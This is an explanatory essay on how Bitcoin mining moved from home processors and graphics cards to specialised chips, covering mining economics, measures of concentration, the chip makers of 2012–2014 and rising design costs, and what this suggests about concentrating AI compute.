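# Bitcoin mining's move from graphics cards to specialised chips, and what it suggests about the concentration of AI compute

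## How Bitcoin mining works and where it can concentrate

Bitcoin mining adds new entries to the ledger of Bitcoin, a digital currency that has run without a central operator since January 2009. Miners around the world use computers to compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the first to solve it receives newly created bitcoin. Mining began as a hobby on home computers. It grew into an industry as miners moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips that do many simple calculations at once, and then, by 2014, to mining chips, which can only compute the function used in Bitcoin's puzzle.

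That history is relevant to AI policy. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power, or compute, gives governments a better means of governing AI than data or algorithms do, because of four properties. Compute is detectable, because large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. In 2020 TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML made, and Nvidia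 held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

Chips will always be physical objects that people can count and lock up, but the concentration of their supply chain depends on market conditions, and Sastry and colleagues grant that it could change. More concentration could also have drawbacks, since they list the centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through compute. It therefore matters whether a change of hardware concentrates computing power or spreads it out. Bitcoin mining has already completed such a change, from graphics cards to specialised chips.

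### The puzzle

A block is a batch of transactions. Anyone who wants to pay in bitcoin broadcasts the payment to the network, where it waits with other unconfirmed payments. A miner picks from these, normally taking the ones that offer the highest fees for their size, and checks that the signatures are valid and that the senders have the money. The miner then writes a short header containing a digest of all the block's transactions, a digest of the previous block, the time, the current target, and a number called the nonce, which the miner can choose freely.

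The fingerprints come from SHA-256, a hash function, which turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, but even the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated one. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) gives the example of "ccaf", whose hash begins 50896e, and "CCAF", whose hash begins 17c791. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from an output to an input. Bitcoin's rules accept a block only if the hash of its header, read as a number, falls below the target, so the miner has to try one nonce after another, computing the hash each time.

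The hashrate is the number of guesses per second. One TH/s is a trillion guesses a second, and one EH/s is a million times that. The whole network ran at about 1,039 EH/s in late November 2026, or roughly 620 sextillion guesses (6.2 × 10²³) for each block. Checking a finished block takes almost no work, because the finder publishes the winning nonce with it. Other computers on the network check the block themselves and reject it if it breaks the rules, for instance by awarding its finder too many coins. Because every header includes the fingerprint of the previous block, anyone who altered an old transaction would have to solve the puzzle again for that block and every block since.

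Whoever finds a valid block receives 3.125 new bitcoin plus the fees from its transactions. The number of new coins began at 50 and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. *Hashprice*, a reference page from the mining-services company Luxor, puts the next halving in April 2028.

Bitcoin's software resets the mining difficulty after every 2,016 blocks, so faster machines increase the overall rate at which blocks are found only until the next reset. At the target rate of one block per ten minutes, 2,016 blocks should take 14 days. The software multiplies the old difficulty by the ratio of those 14 days to the time the blocks actually took. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that miners found the 2,016 blocks ending on 27 November 2026 in 13.0 days, at an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds each, and that the difficulty rose by 7.61%.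 Two weeks earlier, the difficulty had fallen by 9.13% after a stretch of 15.4 days.

### A fixed prize

At 144 blocks a day, all the miners in the world share about 450 new bitcoin daily, however many machines they run. Fees add little, only 0.61% on top in the two weeks that BTC Mining Markets measured. A miner's expected income is its share of the total hashrate multiplied by this nearly fixed prize:

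expected income = (own hashrate ÷ network hashrate) × prize

A miner with 1% of the hashrate can expect to find 1.44 of the 144 blocks mined each day and earn 4.5 bitcoin, before fees. At the hashrate of late November 2026, supplying that 1% would take about 38,000 current machines.

A Bitcoin miner that doubles its capacity mainly takes income from its rivals, whereas a firm that does so in most industries adds to total output. Suppose a hundred miners have a 1% share each, and one replaces its machines with new ones that guess twice as fast on the same electricity. Its share rises to 2 parts in 101, or 1.98%, and every other miner's share falls to 0.99%. Each of the others loses little, but they now have a reason to buy the new machines too. Once they have all done so, every miner is back at 1% and earns what it did before, despite having paid for new equipment. A miner that kept its old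 machines would by then have about half its former income and the same electricity bill.

Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, build their economic model of mining on this fixed prize and point out that it also works against concentration. Each new machine lowers the reward to every existing machine, including those its buyer already owns, so a miner with all the hashrate would gain nothing by adding more. In their simplest version, where every miner faces the same costs and those costs rise in proportion to size, all miners invest equally and mining stays spread out. The fixed prize therefore does not explain on its own why mining became concentrated. The explanation also requires differences in cost, and the largest running cost is electricity.

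### Electricity per guess

A mining machine's efficiency is the electricity it uses per trillion guesses, measured in joules per terahash (J/TH), and lower is better. It equals the machine's power draw divided by its hashrate, since a watt is a joule per second. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, rates its Antminer S21 XP at 3,645 watts and 270 TH/s, or 13.5 J/TH. It rates the newer, liquid-cooled S23 Hyd at 9.5 J/TH.

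To see what the difference is worth, consider 1 TH/s running for a day. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, reports that 1,000 TH/s earned $19.04 a day on 6 December 2026, or 1.90 cents per TH/s. This was a record low, after difficulty rose and the price of bitcoin fell. Running 1 TH/s for a day takes 0.024 kilowatt-hours for each J/TH of the machine's rating, so the S21 XP uses 0.324 kilowatt-hours. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 1.62 cents and leaves 0.28 cents. The table also includes the S23 Hyd and an older Bitmain machine that Belov uses for comparison.

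| Machine | J/TH | Electricity per TH/s a day, at 5 cents per kWh | Left from 1.90 cents of revenue | Electricity price at which the machine breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S23 Hyd | 9.5 | 1.14 cents | 0.76 cents | 8.35 cents per kWh |
| S21 XP | 13.5 | 1.62 cents | 0.28 cents | 5.88 cents per kWh |
| S19K Pro | 23 | 2.76 cents | −0.86 cents | 3.45 cents per kWh |

These calculations leave out repairs, extra cooling, pool fees and the price of the machine. The purchase price matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to buy, but an owner has already paid it and will do best to keep the machine on as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Electricity made up over 80% of cash operating costs among the 49 mining firms that the University of Cambridge surveyed. The firms paid a median electricity price of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the university's report put the average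 efficiency of mining hardware in June 2024 at 28.2 J/TH. At that price and efficiency, a machine would have used about 3 cents of electricity for every 1.90 cents it earned in December 2026, so its owner would have done better to switch it off.

When owners do switch machines off, the network slows and the next reset lowers the difficulty, which raises the income of those who stay. Belov reports an estimated cut of 6.59% for the following reset. With bitcoin's price unchanged, that would raise the S19K Pro's break-even point only to about 3.7 cents, well below the 5 cents in the example.

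A miner's power cost is its efficiency times the price of electricity, so cheap electricity can make up for a less efficient chip. An S19K Pro on 3-cent electricity leaves its owner 0.25 cents per TH/s, nearly as much as an S21 XP on 5-cent electricity. This makes it harder to attribute the concentration of mining to the chips, because the owners who survive a new generation of hardware may be those who got the new machines early or those who had found cheap power.

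### Five layers

"Concentration" can also mean different things depending on what one counts. *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias, 2022) divides blockchain systems into eight layers, from hardware and software to governance and geography. For each layer, it identifies which resource matters, who controls it, and what could go wrong if too few people did. For a history of mining hardware, five layers are enough: chip manufacturing, chip design, machine ownership, the sites where machines run, and the pools through which owners combine their hashrate.

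A dominant foundry could decide which chip designers get production capacity and how soon. A government with authority over the foundry could make that decision instead. Neither would have much control over machines that customers had already plugged in.

A dominant designer would choose who receives the most efficient machines first and at what price, or could keep them for its own mining. Where a few joules per terahash separate profit from loss, the designer would therefore influence which miners stay in business. Ovezik and colleagues worry more about security. Machines from one vendor can share a defect, and if many failed at once, the hashrate would drop, blocks would slow down until the next difficulty reset, and an attacker would need less equipment to gain a majority. A designer could also build in a hidden way to control the machines, though cryptographic techniques may reduce this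 danger.

An owner with more than half of all the hashrate could do the most direct damage, by keeping chosen transactions out of the ledger or rewriting recent blocks to spend the same coins twice. The University of Cambridge report estimates that in early 2025 such a majority would have required 1.74 million Bitmain S21 Pro machines, costing $11 billion, and 6.1 gigawatts of power, costing $7.3 million a day. The report calls this a simplification, and the estimate is too low for a newcomer. That many machines would have equalled half the hashrate at the time, which is enough for someone who took over existing machines, but someone adding new ones to the network would have needed about twice as many. A stronger protection than the expense may be that a successful attack would destroy the value of the attacker's own equipment, which has no other use. This would deter an owner who wants to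 make money, but not a government that wants to do harm.

The operator of a mining site does not have to own the machines in it, but it controls their electricity and internet connection and can cut off both. If many sites are in one region, a power failure or a change in the law can stop them at the same time.

A mining pool combines the hashrate of many owners and divides the rewards among them. The pool's operator usually decides what goes into each block, while the members' machines only do the guessing. Ovezik and colleagues note that members often do not check the blocks' contents. A pool with a large share of the hashrate can therefore leave out transactions without owning any machines, and it could keep rewards that belong to its members. But its power is less secure than a machine owner's, because members who notice can switch their machines to another pool.

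### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure for any layer is the top-n share, the combined share of the n largest parties. It doesn't show how those parties compare with each other. In a market with forty firms at 1% each and four larger ones, the top-four share is 60% whether the larger firms have 15% each or one has 48% and the other three have 4% each, though these are very different markets.

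The Herfindahl index distinguishes these two markets. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so large firms count disproportionately, and it reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The more even market scores 940 and the lopsided one 2,392. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about eleven for the more even market and about four for the lopsided one. In 2020, TSMC had 90% of the market for advanced chip manufacture and Samsung had 10%, which gives a score of 8,200.

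The index doesn't show whether any miner has more than 50% of the hashrate, which matters greatly for Bitcoin. A network split evenly between two miners scores 5,000. A network where one miner has 51% and 49 others have 1% each scores only 2,650, even though the largest miner can rewrite the ledger. Ovezik and colleagues propose a test that a system fails if, at any layer, a single legal person controls enough to break one of its essential properties. This is a low bar, because a few parties acting together could do the same harm in a system that passes.

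However it is measured, concentration in one layer is a poor guide to concentration in the others. According to Arnosti and Weinberg, four pools accounted for more than half of all blocks in 2018, but a report they cite found that ownership was more dispersed, with eleven large mining organisations needed to make up a majority of the hashrate. Four years later, Ovezik and colleagues found four pools with over 75% of the hashrate and a market centred on four makers of mining chips, but miners in 95 countries. Accurate figures could therefore support calling Bitcoin either centralised or decentralised. Pool shares are the most widely quoted, mainly because they are public. Ownership is much harder to observe, and Ovezik and colleagues had only what they call folklore evidence for their impression that it is diverse. The University of Cambridge survey gives a rough check for 2024, when its 49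 firms together ran nearly 48% of the hashrate, or about 1% each on average. Hardware supply was far more concentrated, with Bitmain alone providing 82%.

Sastry and colleagues' figures for AI also each cover a single layer. TSMC's share is of chip manufacturing, and Nvidia's is of chip design. If a rival chip took half of Nvidia's sales, TSMC's position would not change as long as TSMC manufactured the rival chip too. Neither share measures ownership of the finished chips.

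## 2009 to 2014: from home computers to mining chips

Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, expected specialists to take over mining. Nakamoto announced the design on a cryptography mailing list on 31 October 2008. Two days later, James A. Donald objected on the list that the system could not grow large, because with hundreds of millions of users every computer on the network would have to receive and keep most past payments. Nakamoto (2008) replied in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* that only people trying to create new coins would need to do so. Most users would do this at first, but as the network grew, the work would pass to specialists with "server farms of specialized hardware".

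Nakamoto repeated this view in a forum post of 29 July 2010, which David Rosenthal quotes in *The Gaslit Asset Class* (2025), on the blog DSHR. Nakamoto expected the few remaining nodes, the computers that check and store the ledger, to be "big server farms". In both messages, Nakamoto's reason was the burden of handling a growing number of payments. The prediction instead came true because of competition over the puzzle, which had pushed home computers out of mining by 2013, when Bitcoin still had far fewer than hundreds of millions of users.

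Posting to the Bitcoin forum as satoshi, in *Re: A few suggestions*, Nakamoto asked for a "gentleman's agreement" to put off a race to mine with GPUs for as long as possible. Nakamoto argued that this would spare newcomers from struggling with graphics drivers and let anyone with an ordinary processor keep competing on fairly equal terms. Nakamoto also pointed out that if everyone bought faster machines, nobody would earn more than before.

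On 10 May 2010 Laszlo Hanyecz announced on the forum a way to mine with a GPU. Bitcoin Institute's *Laszlo Hanyecz recalls Satoshi's pushback on premature GPU mining* reports that Hanyecz, in later interviews, remembered a private email from Nakamoto about this. Nakamoto thought it inevitable that clusters of GPUs would one day "hog all the generated coins", but did not want to bring that day closer, as Hanyecz recalled it. Mike Hearn (2014), a Bitcoin developer, took the proposed agreement as an attempt to spread the coins as evenly as possible. Such an appeal had little chance of working because the prize was fixed, so the first miners to ignore it would gain the most, and nobody could punish them.

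Nakamoto wanted to postpone specialisation but does not seem to have expected to prevent it. Courtois and Bahack (2014), in *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency*, call specialised mining machines a "violation" of the original idea, because Nakamoto's design paper has every node trying to create blocks. Nakamoto's reply to Donald, written within days of the design paper, makes this reading hard to accept.

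### Processors and graphics cards

In *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, Taylor (2017), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, reconstructs the history of mining machines, largely from forum posts by the people who built and used them. Bitcoin's starting difficulty corresponded to about 7 million guesses a second across the whole network, which four to eight ordinary processor cores could supply. With better software and overclocking (running a chip faster than its rated speed), a high-end six-core Intel processor eventually reached 33 million guesses a second, or 0.033 GH/s. One GH/s is a billion guesses a second, and 1 TH/s is a thousand GH/s.

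The mining program is a short loop that tries one nonce after another, applying SHA-256 twice each time. The function takes in 512 bits at a time and puts them through 64 rounds of additions, logical operations and rotations on 32-bit numbers. (A rotation shifts the digits of a binary number along and moves those that fall off one end to the other.) Each round needs the result of the previous one, so splitting a single hash among many processors doesn't work. But each nonce can be tested independently, so a thousand processors can try a thousand nonces at once.

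An ordinary processor makes poor use of this, because much of its circuitry exists to speed up irregular programs. A GPU has far more arithmetic units, each of them simple. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Why a GPU mines faster than a CPU*, a processor core can carry out four or eight 32-bit instructions per clock cycle, while AMD's Radeon HD 5970 can carry out 3,200. The card's clock was slower, but a single $350 card made guesses more than five times as fast as four 12-core processors that together cost about $4,700. A miner using the card therefore got at least 67 times as many guesses per dollar of hardware.

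Developers released mining software for Nvidia's cards in September 2010, and a month later they released a version in OpenCL, a programming language that AMD's cards could also run. AMD's cards were much better for mining. PC Perspective's *Analysis and Conclusions* (2011) puts AMD's Radeon HD 6990 at 2,550 billion simple instructions a second and Nvidia's GTX 590 at 1,243 billion. According to *AMD Radeon 3x faster on bitcoin mining SHA-256 hashing performance*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, AMD's chips could also rotate a 32-bit number in one instruction, while Nvidia's needed two. When a later Nvidia design reduced this to one, the instruction count for SHA-256 fell from 3,202 to 2,550. Taylor gives 0.155 GH/s for one of Nvidia's best consumer cards and 0.675 GH/s for AMD's $450 Radeon HD 7970.

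Bitcoin's price rose from 8 cents in July 2010 to over $30 in mid-2011, and people who had built one mining computer went on to build more. Forum users worked out a standard layout, with five cards hung in the open air above a cheap motherboard and all powered by one large power supply. Errors did little harm, since a wrong calculation usually wastes only one guess. *Bitcoin Mining*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, notes that overclocking a card by 50% was worthwhile even if 30% of its results were wrong, because the card would still produce slightly more correct results than at normal speed (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05).

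Electricity and heat limited how many graphics cards a miner could run at home. Each card drew about 300 watts, so a large collection needed more power than a house could supply. Taylor reports that most successful operations moved to warehouses with plenty of air and cheap industrial electricity. One builder's rack held 69 cards, which at that rate would draw about 21 kilowatts, and was cooled by twelve household box fans. Gizmodo's *Digital Drills* describes another installation, at its peak in late 2011, in a rented warehouse with three tons of air conditioning. Miners had also begun to combine in pools in November 2010, when a single high-end card would have needed several months to find a block. The moves to warehouses and pools began before anyone had a mining chip, so specialised hardware can't have started them, although it may have taken them further.

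### FPGAs

A GPU runs SHA-256 as a program, fetching each instruction, carrying it out on a general-purpose unit and storing the result. In June 2011 developers published the first free designs for mining on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture. A designer could build the rounds of SHA-256 as separate stages of circuitry, arranged in sequence. At every clock tick, each stage passes its intermediate result to the next and takes in a new one. A single guess takes many ticks to pass through all the stages, but the chip finishes one guess every tick.

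A board with four such chips, running at 216 MHz, made 0.86 GH/s and cost $1,060. It was about a quarter faster than the Radeon HD 7970 but cost more than twice as much. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that became the most successful commercial seller of FPGA miners, offered nearly the same speed for $599, which was slightly more per guess than the Radeon cost.

The larger gain was in power use. Taylor gives both 39 and 60 watts for a four-chip board, compared with 200 for the graphics card, and estimates that efficiency improved by up to five times. At that rate, the electricity saved would cover an FPGA's higher price in a year or two. Anyone who could assemble a PC could set up graphics cards, but programming an FPGA took training. Taylor thinks FPGAs would eventually have replaced graphics cards because of the cost of electricity, but the first mining chips arrived in early 2013, before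 that could happen.

The table compares typical hardware from each stage, with a range where accounts differ.

| Hardware | Hashrate (GH/s) | Power (watts) | Price | J/TH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor: Intel Core i7-990X, overclocked | 0.033 | – | – | several million |
| Graphics card: AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 0.65–0.675 | 200–250 | $450 | 300,000–385,000 |
| FPGA: board with four Xilinx chips | 0.86 | 39–60 | $1,060 | 45,000–70,000 |
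| Mining chips: Avalon, first batch | 66 | 440–600 | $1,299 | 6,700–9,100 |
| Mining chip: ASICMiner USB stick | 0.33 | 2.5 | 2 bitcoin at first | 7,600 |
| Mining chips: Butterfly Labs Jalapeno | 4.5–5.5 | 30 | $149 | 5,500–6,700 |

The Avalon made about 98 times as many guesses as the graphics card for less than three times the price, which cut the cost of 1 GH/s from about $670 to $20. Further improvements followed within months, and by mid-2013 BitFury, a newer maker, had a chip that used about 800 J/TH. In October 2013, Courtois, Grajek and Naik estimated in *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* that efficiency had improved about 10,000-fold since Bitcoin began. The table's rough figure for processors is based on that estimate. The first Avalon used at least 500 times as much electricity per guess as Bitmain's current S21 XP.

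### Why a fixed circuit wins by so much

In *ASIC Clouds*, Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues (2016) designed their own mining chip to study what specialised data centres could achieve. Their work shows why mining suits a fixed circuit so well.

A GPU devotes circuitry and power to reading instructions so that it can run any program. Bitcoin miners don't need this flexibility because they always repeat the same few thousand operations. In the chip designed by Magaki and colleagues, the two SHA-256 hashes make up 99% of the work and are computed in a pipeline of 128 stages, one for each round of the two hashes.

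Mining also needs almost no memory. A chip can make billions of guesses by slightly changing the same 512-bit input, and it holds intermediate results in small registers between the stages of the calculation. It therefore needs no separate memory, and hashing circuits can fill nearly all of the silicon.

The units also don't have to communicate with each other. Each can work through its own nonces and report only the rare one that succeeds. A designer can therefore draw one hashing unit and copy it across the chip, then put many chips on a board and many boards in a building, without any fast connections between them. Ravi Iyengar, the chief executive of the chip start-up CoinTerra, said in 2013 that control circuits took up less than 2% of the company's chip. By contrast, a comparable system that Magaki and colleagues designed for neural networks needed memory on the chips and high-speed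 links between chips.

The advantage of specialised chips is clearest when both chips come from the same generation of manufacturing. Engineers name these generations in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into a given area. The Radeon HD 7970 graphics card used a 28 nm chip. In the same process, one hashing unit from Magaki and colleagues' design occupies 0.66 square millimetres, makes 0.83 GH/s and uses about 1.3 watts. This one unit would outperform the whole graphics card while using about a two-hundredth of the electricity per guess. These figures come from design software and leave out fans and power supplies, so a finished machine would do somewhat worse. But working machines were also much more efficient than graphics cards. Taylor calculates that ASICMiner's USB stick was 40 times as efficient as the Radeon, even though its 130 nm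 chip was several generations older.

Mining chips have fixed circuits, so every one of them would become worthless if Bitcoin adopted a different hash function. In May 2013 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky proposed such a change at a conference in San Diego, and Courtois and colleagues thought some change was likely. They also noted that a community that had invested heavily in mining chips might refuse. So once enough people own the chips, the function becomes harder to change, which makes it safer to design more of them.

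### The race to build the first mining chip

Before a foundry can make a chip, someone has to pay a one-time design cost. Much of this pays for masks, the stencils the foundry uses to print the circuits. According to Taylor, the masks for a 65 nm mining chip cost about $500,000. This was a small sum for the chip industry but far more than most hobbyists who wanted such a chip could afford. The first three makers raised the money in different ways.

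Butterfly Labs began taking orders in June 2012 for machines based on a 65 nm chip that did not yet exist. The $149 Jalapeno was to run at 4.5 GH/s, the $1,299 Single at 60 GH/s, and the $30,000 Mini Rig at 1,500 GH/s. At these prices, a dollar would buy 20 to 50 times as much mining power as it would if spent on graphics cards. Customers ordered more than $250,000 worth on the first day. The company also had venture capital from investors it did not name. By November, miners estimated its advance orders at $2 million to $4 million, according to the blogger mrb's *Company Announces 65nm Chip for Mining Bitcoins, Funded with Venture Capital*.

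Three Chinese founders started ASICMiner in early July 2012, in part to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier of mining chips and so gaining control of Bitcoin's ledger. They chose a 130 nm process and at first planned for ASICMiner to run all the machines itself and pay the coins out to shareholders, rather than sell any machines. After answering hundreds of questions on the forum, the founders sold 163,962 shares for about $160,000 on an online exchange that dealt in bitcoin. The sale closed on 27 August, and they had physical chips by 28 December.

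Avalon, which like ASICMiner was based in Shenzhen, raised the money from its customers. One founder, N.G. Zhang, was already well regarded among miners for designing a popular FPGA board. Avalon used a 110 nm process at TSMC, for which mrb, in *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race*, puts the one-time cost at $200,000 to $300,000. It covered that cost by selling 300 machines in advance at $1,299 each, for a total of about $390,000. On 30 January 2013, the Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik became the first customer to receive a machine with mining chips. ASICMiner had its first 2 TH/s running by 14 February. Butterfly Labs, the first to take orders, did not begin shipping until April. A fourth project, bASIC, had attempted a 90 nm chip but gave up in January after delays led customers to cancel their orders.

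All three successful makers thus used processes well behind the 28 nm of then-current graphics cards. They could do so because even a mining chip made on an older process easily beat a graphics card, their only competition. This kept the price of entry down to a few hundred thousand dollars, which a small team with a good reputation could raise from strangers online. Taylor (2013), in *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon*, saw this as a possible model for the chip industry, since early users had organised and paid for hardware that beat anything Intel, Nvidia or AMD could offer them. Taylor later wrote, on a page at UC San Diego, that large data-centre companies had confirmed the prediction by developing chips for their own needs.

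The first machines were very powerful compared with the network they joined. According to *Bitcoin grows up, gets its own hardware*, a 2013 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, about 300 Avalons would have exceeded the hashrate of the entire network. The first customer reportedly earned 11 to 15 bitcoin a day, out of the 3,600 that all miners then shared, which supports this. Since each Avalon ran at 66 GH/s, that share implies a network of about 16 to 22 TH/s, and 300 Avalons would have made 19.8 TH/s.

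Avalon's first batch was also 300 machines. A single buyer could have bought the whole batch for $390,000 and controlled about half of the network's computing power once the machines were running, enough or nearly enough to rewrite recent blocks. The danger would have been brief, because others were building machines too. By August 2013 the network had reached 500 TH/s.

### Selling machines or mining with them

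The first Avalon earned about $210 a day, repaying its price in roughly a week. The Princeton post discussed three possible reasons to sell such a machine instead of keeping it secret and mining with it. Buyers might have cheaper electricity, or Avalon might have needed advance sales to pay for manufacture. Butterfly Labs gave the third reason, that spreading machines widely protected Bitcoin from a takeover. The post's author found none of these fully convincing, and ASICMiner's decision to mine showed that a maker could raise money without giving up its machines.

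CoinTerra, a start-up in Austin, Texas, faced the same choice a few months later. In August 2013 it was taking orders for a $14,000 machine that would run at 2 TH/s and ship in December. Cutress (2013), in *The Rush to Bitcoin ASICs*, calculated that the machine would earn $54,000 a month at August's rates and asked CoinTerra's Iyengar why the company didn't follow ASICMiner's example. Iyengar replied that selling shares in a mining operation might be illegal in the United States, that exchanging bitcoin for cash could bring the company under the rules for money services, and that CoinTerra wanted to be a hardware company first.

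The $54,000 a month was too optimistic in any case. CoinTerra planned to ship a thousand of these machines in December, adding 2,000 TH/s to a network that had 500 TH/s. That alone would have cut each machine's income to about $11,000 a month at the same bitcoin price, and other makers were also preparing to ship. A maker that sells its machines is paid before their income falls, so the customer bears the drop.

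Keeping the machines could still have earned CoinTerra more than selling them. The thousand machines would have made up 80% of the enlarged network and earned about $360,000 a day before electricity costs, matching the entire $14 million in sales within six weeks. But CoinTerra had raised only $1.5 million from investors. It would have had to build the machines without its customers' money and find a site with 1.2 megawatts of power. It would also have been betting that bitcoin's price would hold and that rivals would be late. The choice between selling and keeping machines therefore depended heavily on how much money a maker started with.

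ASICMiner ended up doing both. Its machines supplied up to 30% of the network's hashrate in 2013, and by October its shares had returned 40 times what the first investors paid. But it struggled to expand its data centre fast enough, so it began selling circuit boards and then the USB sticks.

Better-funded makers later had strong reasons to mine. Taylor explains that a maker running its own chips can start them sooner, because it doesn't have to package and ship them or tune each machine to meet the advertised specifications. It can also design the chip, the machine and the building to fit each other. According to Magaki and colleagues, most makers had moved away from selling to the public by 2016. This matters for concentration because a maker that dominates chip design may own little of the hashrate if it sells its machines, but will also lead in ownership if it keeps them.

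### Late deliveries

Customers who paid in advance took a further risk, because a mining machine loses value while its buyer waits for it. Taylor calculates that difficulty rose by an average of 13.7% every two weeks from 2009 to 2017. At that rate, a machine earns about 57% of its lifetime bitcoin in its first three months and another 25% in the next three.

Butterfly Labs promised its first machines for November 2012 but began shipping five months late. At the average rate of growth in mining difficulty, that delay cuts the amount of bitcoin a machine produces to a quarter of what it would have been. Difficulty rose faster than average in 2013, so many customers will have lost more.

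Butterfly Labs fell behind on deliveries mainly because its chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, which forced it to redesign every machine. The Jalapeno, for example, needed two chips to reach the speed expected of one. The company had advertised energy use of 1,000 joules per terahash (J/TH), but its machines used about 6,000. It took nearly a year to clear its backlog, and Cutress reported in August 2013 that it was still far behind on several models.

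Bitcoin's price rose from about $19 at the end of January 2013 to over $1,200 in November, which saved many late customers from a loss in dollars. They might still have done better to buy bitcoin instead of a machine, since they would have gained from the same rise. The first Avalon customers paid the equivalent of 108 bitcoin. A machine earning 11 bitcoin a day recovered that in ten days, but only customers near the front of the queue could earn it back so quickly.

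Other buyers never received anything. Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs* includes both genuine chips and about forty ventures, most of them from 2013 to 2015, whose claims the editors considered doubtful or dishonest. Several advertised with doctored photographs of other companies' chips.

### More makers, but less equal access

Despite these failures, mining chips at first increased the number of firms supplying hardware. Graphics cards had come from two companies, AMD and Nvidia, and AMD's were so much better for mining that miners had little choice. The Bitcoin Wiki lists eighteen makers that had released a mining chip or sent a finished design to a foundry by the end of January 2014. Some were marginal, such as ASICrising, which produced only a limited run, and Btc-Digger, whose chip went into a small number of machines. Excluding half a dozen such cases still leaves about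 twelve makers, up from two.

The new firms also had several foundries to choose from. Avalon and the Swedish firm KnCMiner used TSMC, Butterfly Labs and CoinTerra used GlobalFoundries, BitFury used UMC, and a smaller Chinese maker used SMIC. The newest process did not always produce the most efficient machine. BitFury's 55 nm chip, which its engineers had laid out by hand, used about 800 J/TH. The 28 nm machines from CoinTerra, which had promised 600 J/TH, and its rival HashFast used more than 1,100.

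Firms could enter the market without designing a chip. Avalon sold more than a hundred batches of 10,000 chips, at about $78,000 a batch, to anyone who wanted to build machines with them. BitFury also sold individual chips, which other companies built into products ranging from USB sticks to large circuit boards.

So many makers entered the market partly because the large chip companies stayed out. Iyengar told Cutress that, based on conversations with Intel and others, the large companies still considered Bitcoin too small a market but were watching it. The new makers therefore had to compete only with graphics cards and one another. They were also unequal in size, since ASICMiner alone had at one point supplied nearly a third of the hashrate.

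Equipment also became harder for ordinary miners to get. AMD and Nvidia sold graphics cards through ordinary shops to millions of people who had no interest in Bitcoin, so a newcomer could buy the same card as an established miner and later sell it to a gamer. Once mining chips had pushed up the difficulty, those cards were useless for mining. According to an estimate in the University of New Mexico slides, a hundred of them would need 173 years to find a block. Newcomers now had to buy from specialised makers, which decided who received machines first. Avalon's third batch, 600 machines at more than $7,500 each, sold out within 15 minutes. Taylor reports that large mining operations negotiated to receive the first batches of each new model, so they had the machines during the months when those machines earned the most.

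## 2014 to 2026: chip design narrows to Bitmain and a few rivals

At the start of 2014 about a dozen firms were making mining chips. In 2019 David Vorick, who ran a small maker called Obelisk, counted five main makers of mining machines: Bitmain, MicroBT (which sells its machines as Whatsminer), Innosilicon, Canaan (which made the Avalon machines of 2013) and Bitfury. By mid-2024 three of them, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, had supplied 99% of the hashrate in the University of Cambridge survey. Bitfury, whose hand-drawn chip had beaten newer designs in 2013, was by then one of at least seven firms sharing the last 0.9%.

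### Costs that rise with each generation

In 2013 the masks for a 65 nm mining chip cost about $500,000. In a 2019 talk, *ASIC design for mining*, Vorick said it cost $3 million to $5 million just to make the masks for a 16 or 14 nm chip and get a foundry interested. The $390,000 that Avalon collected from its first customers would have covered about a tenth of that. Avalon had saved money by using an old process, but newcomers no longer could, because by 2019 a new chip had to beat other mining chips. Vorick thought that chips made at 28 nm or above would generally fail to do so.

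The leading chips had reached 3 nm by 2024. A single mistake in the last stage before production can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Ahmad (2025) in *Could ASICs give bitcoin mining its PC moment?*, published on the site of Proto, the mining-hardware business of the payments company Block.

A one-time design cost of $4 million adds $4,000 to the cost of each machine if the maker builds 1,000 of them, but only $40 if it builds 100,000. Vorick estimated that Bitmain could build its Antminer S15 for about $1,200, so design costs alone could leave a maker with a short production run unable to compete on price.

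A competitive design is also harder to buy than the masks. Most of the chip industry describes a circuit in code and lets software place the wires. According to Vorick, engineers place the wires themselves on every competitive mining chip, with results two to five times better than the software's. This is worth the effort because SHA-256 is simple and never changes. Engineers can also save about 5% of the work by leaving out the last seven of the 128 rounds, since it is usually clear by round 121 whether a guess has failed. Bitfury also ran its chips at 0.27 volts. Most of the ready-made circuit blocks that foundries supply are qualified only for about 0.6 volts, so a maker that wants such a low voltage has to design its own. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage, so a circuit at 0.27 volts uses about a fifth as much per switch as one at 0.6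 volts.

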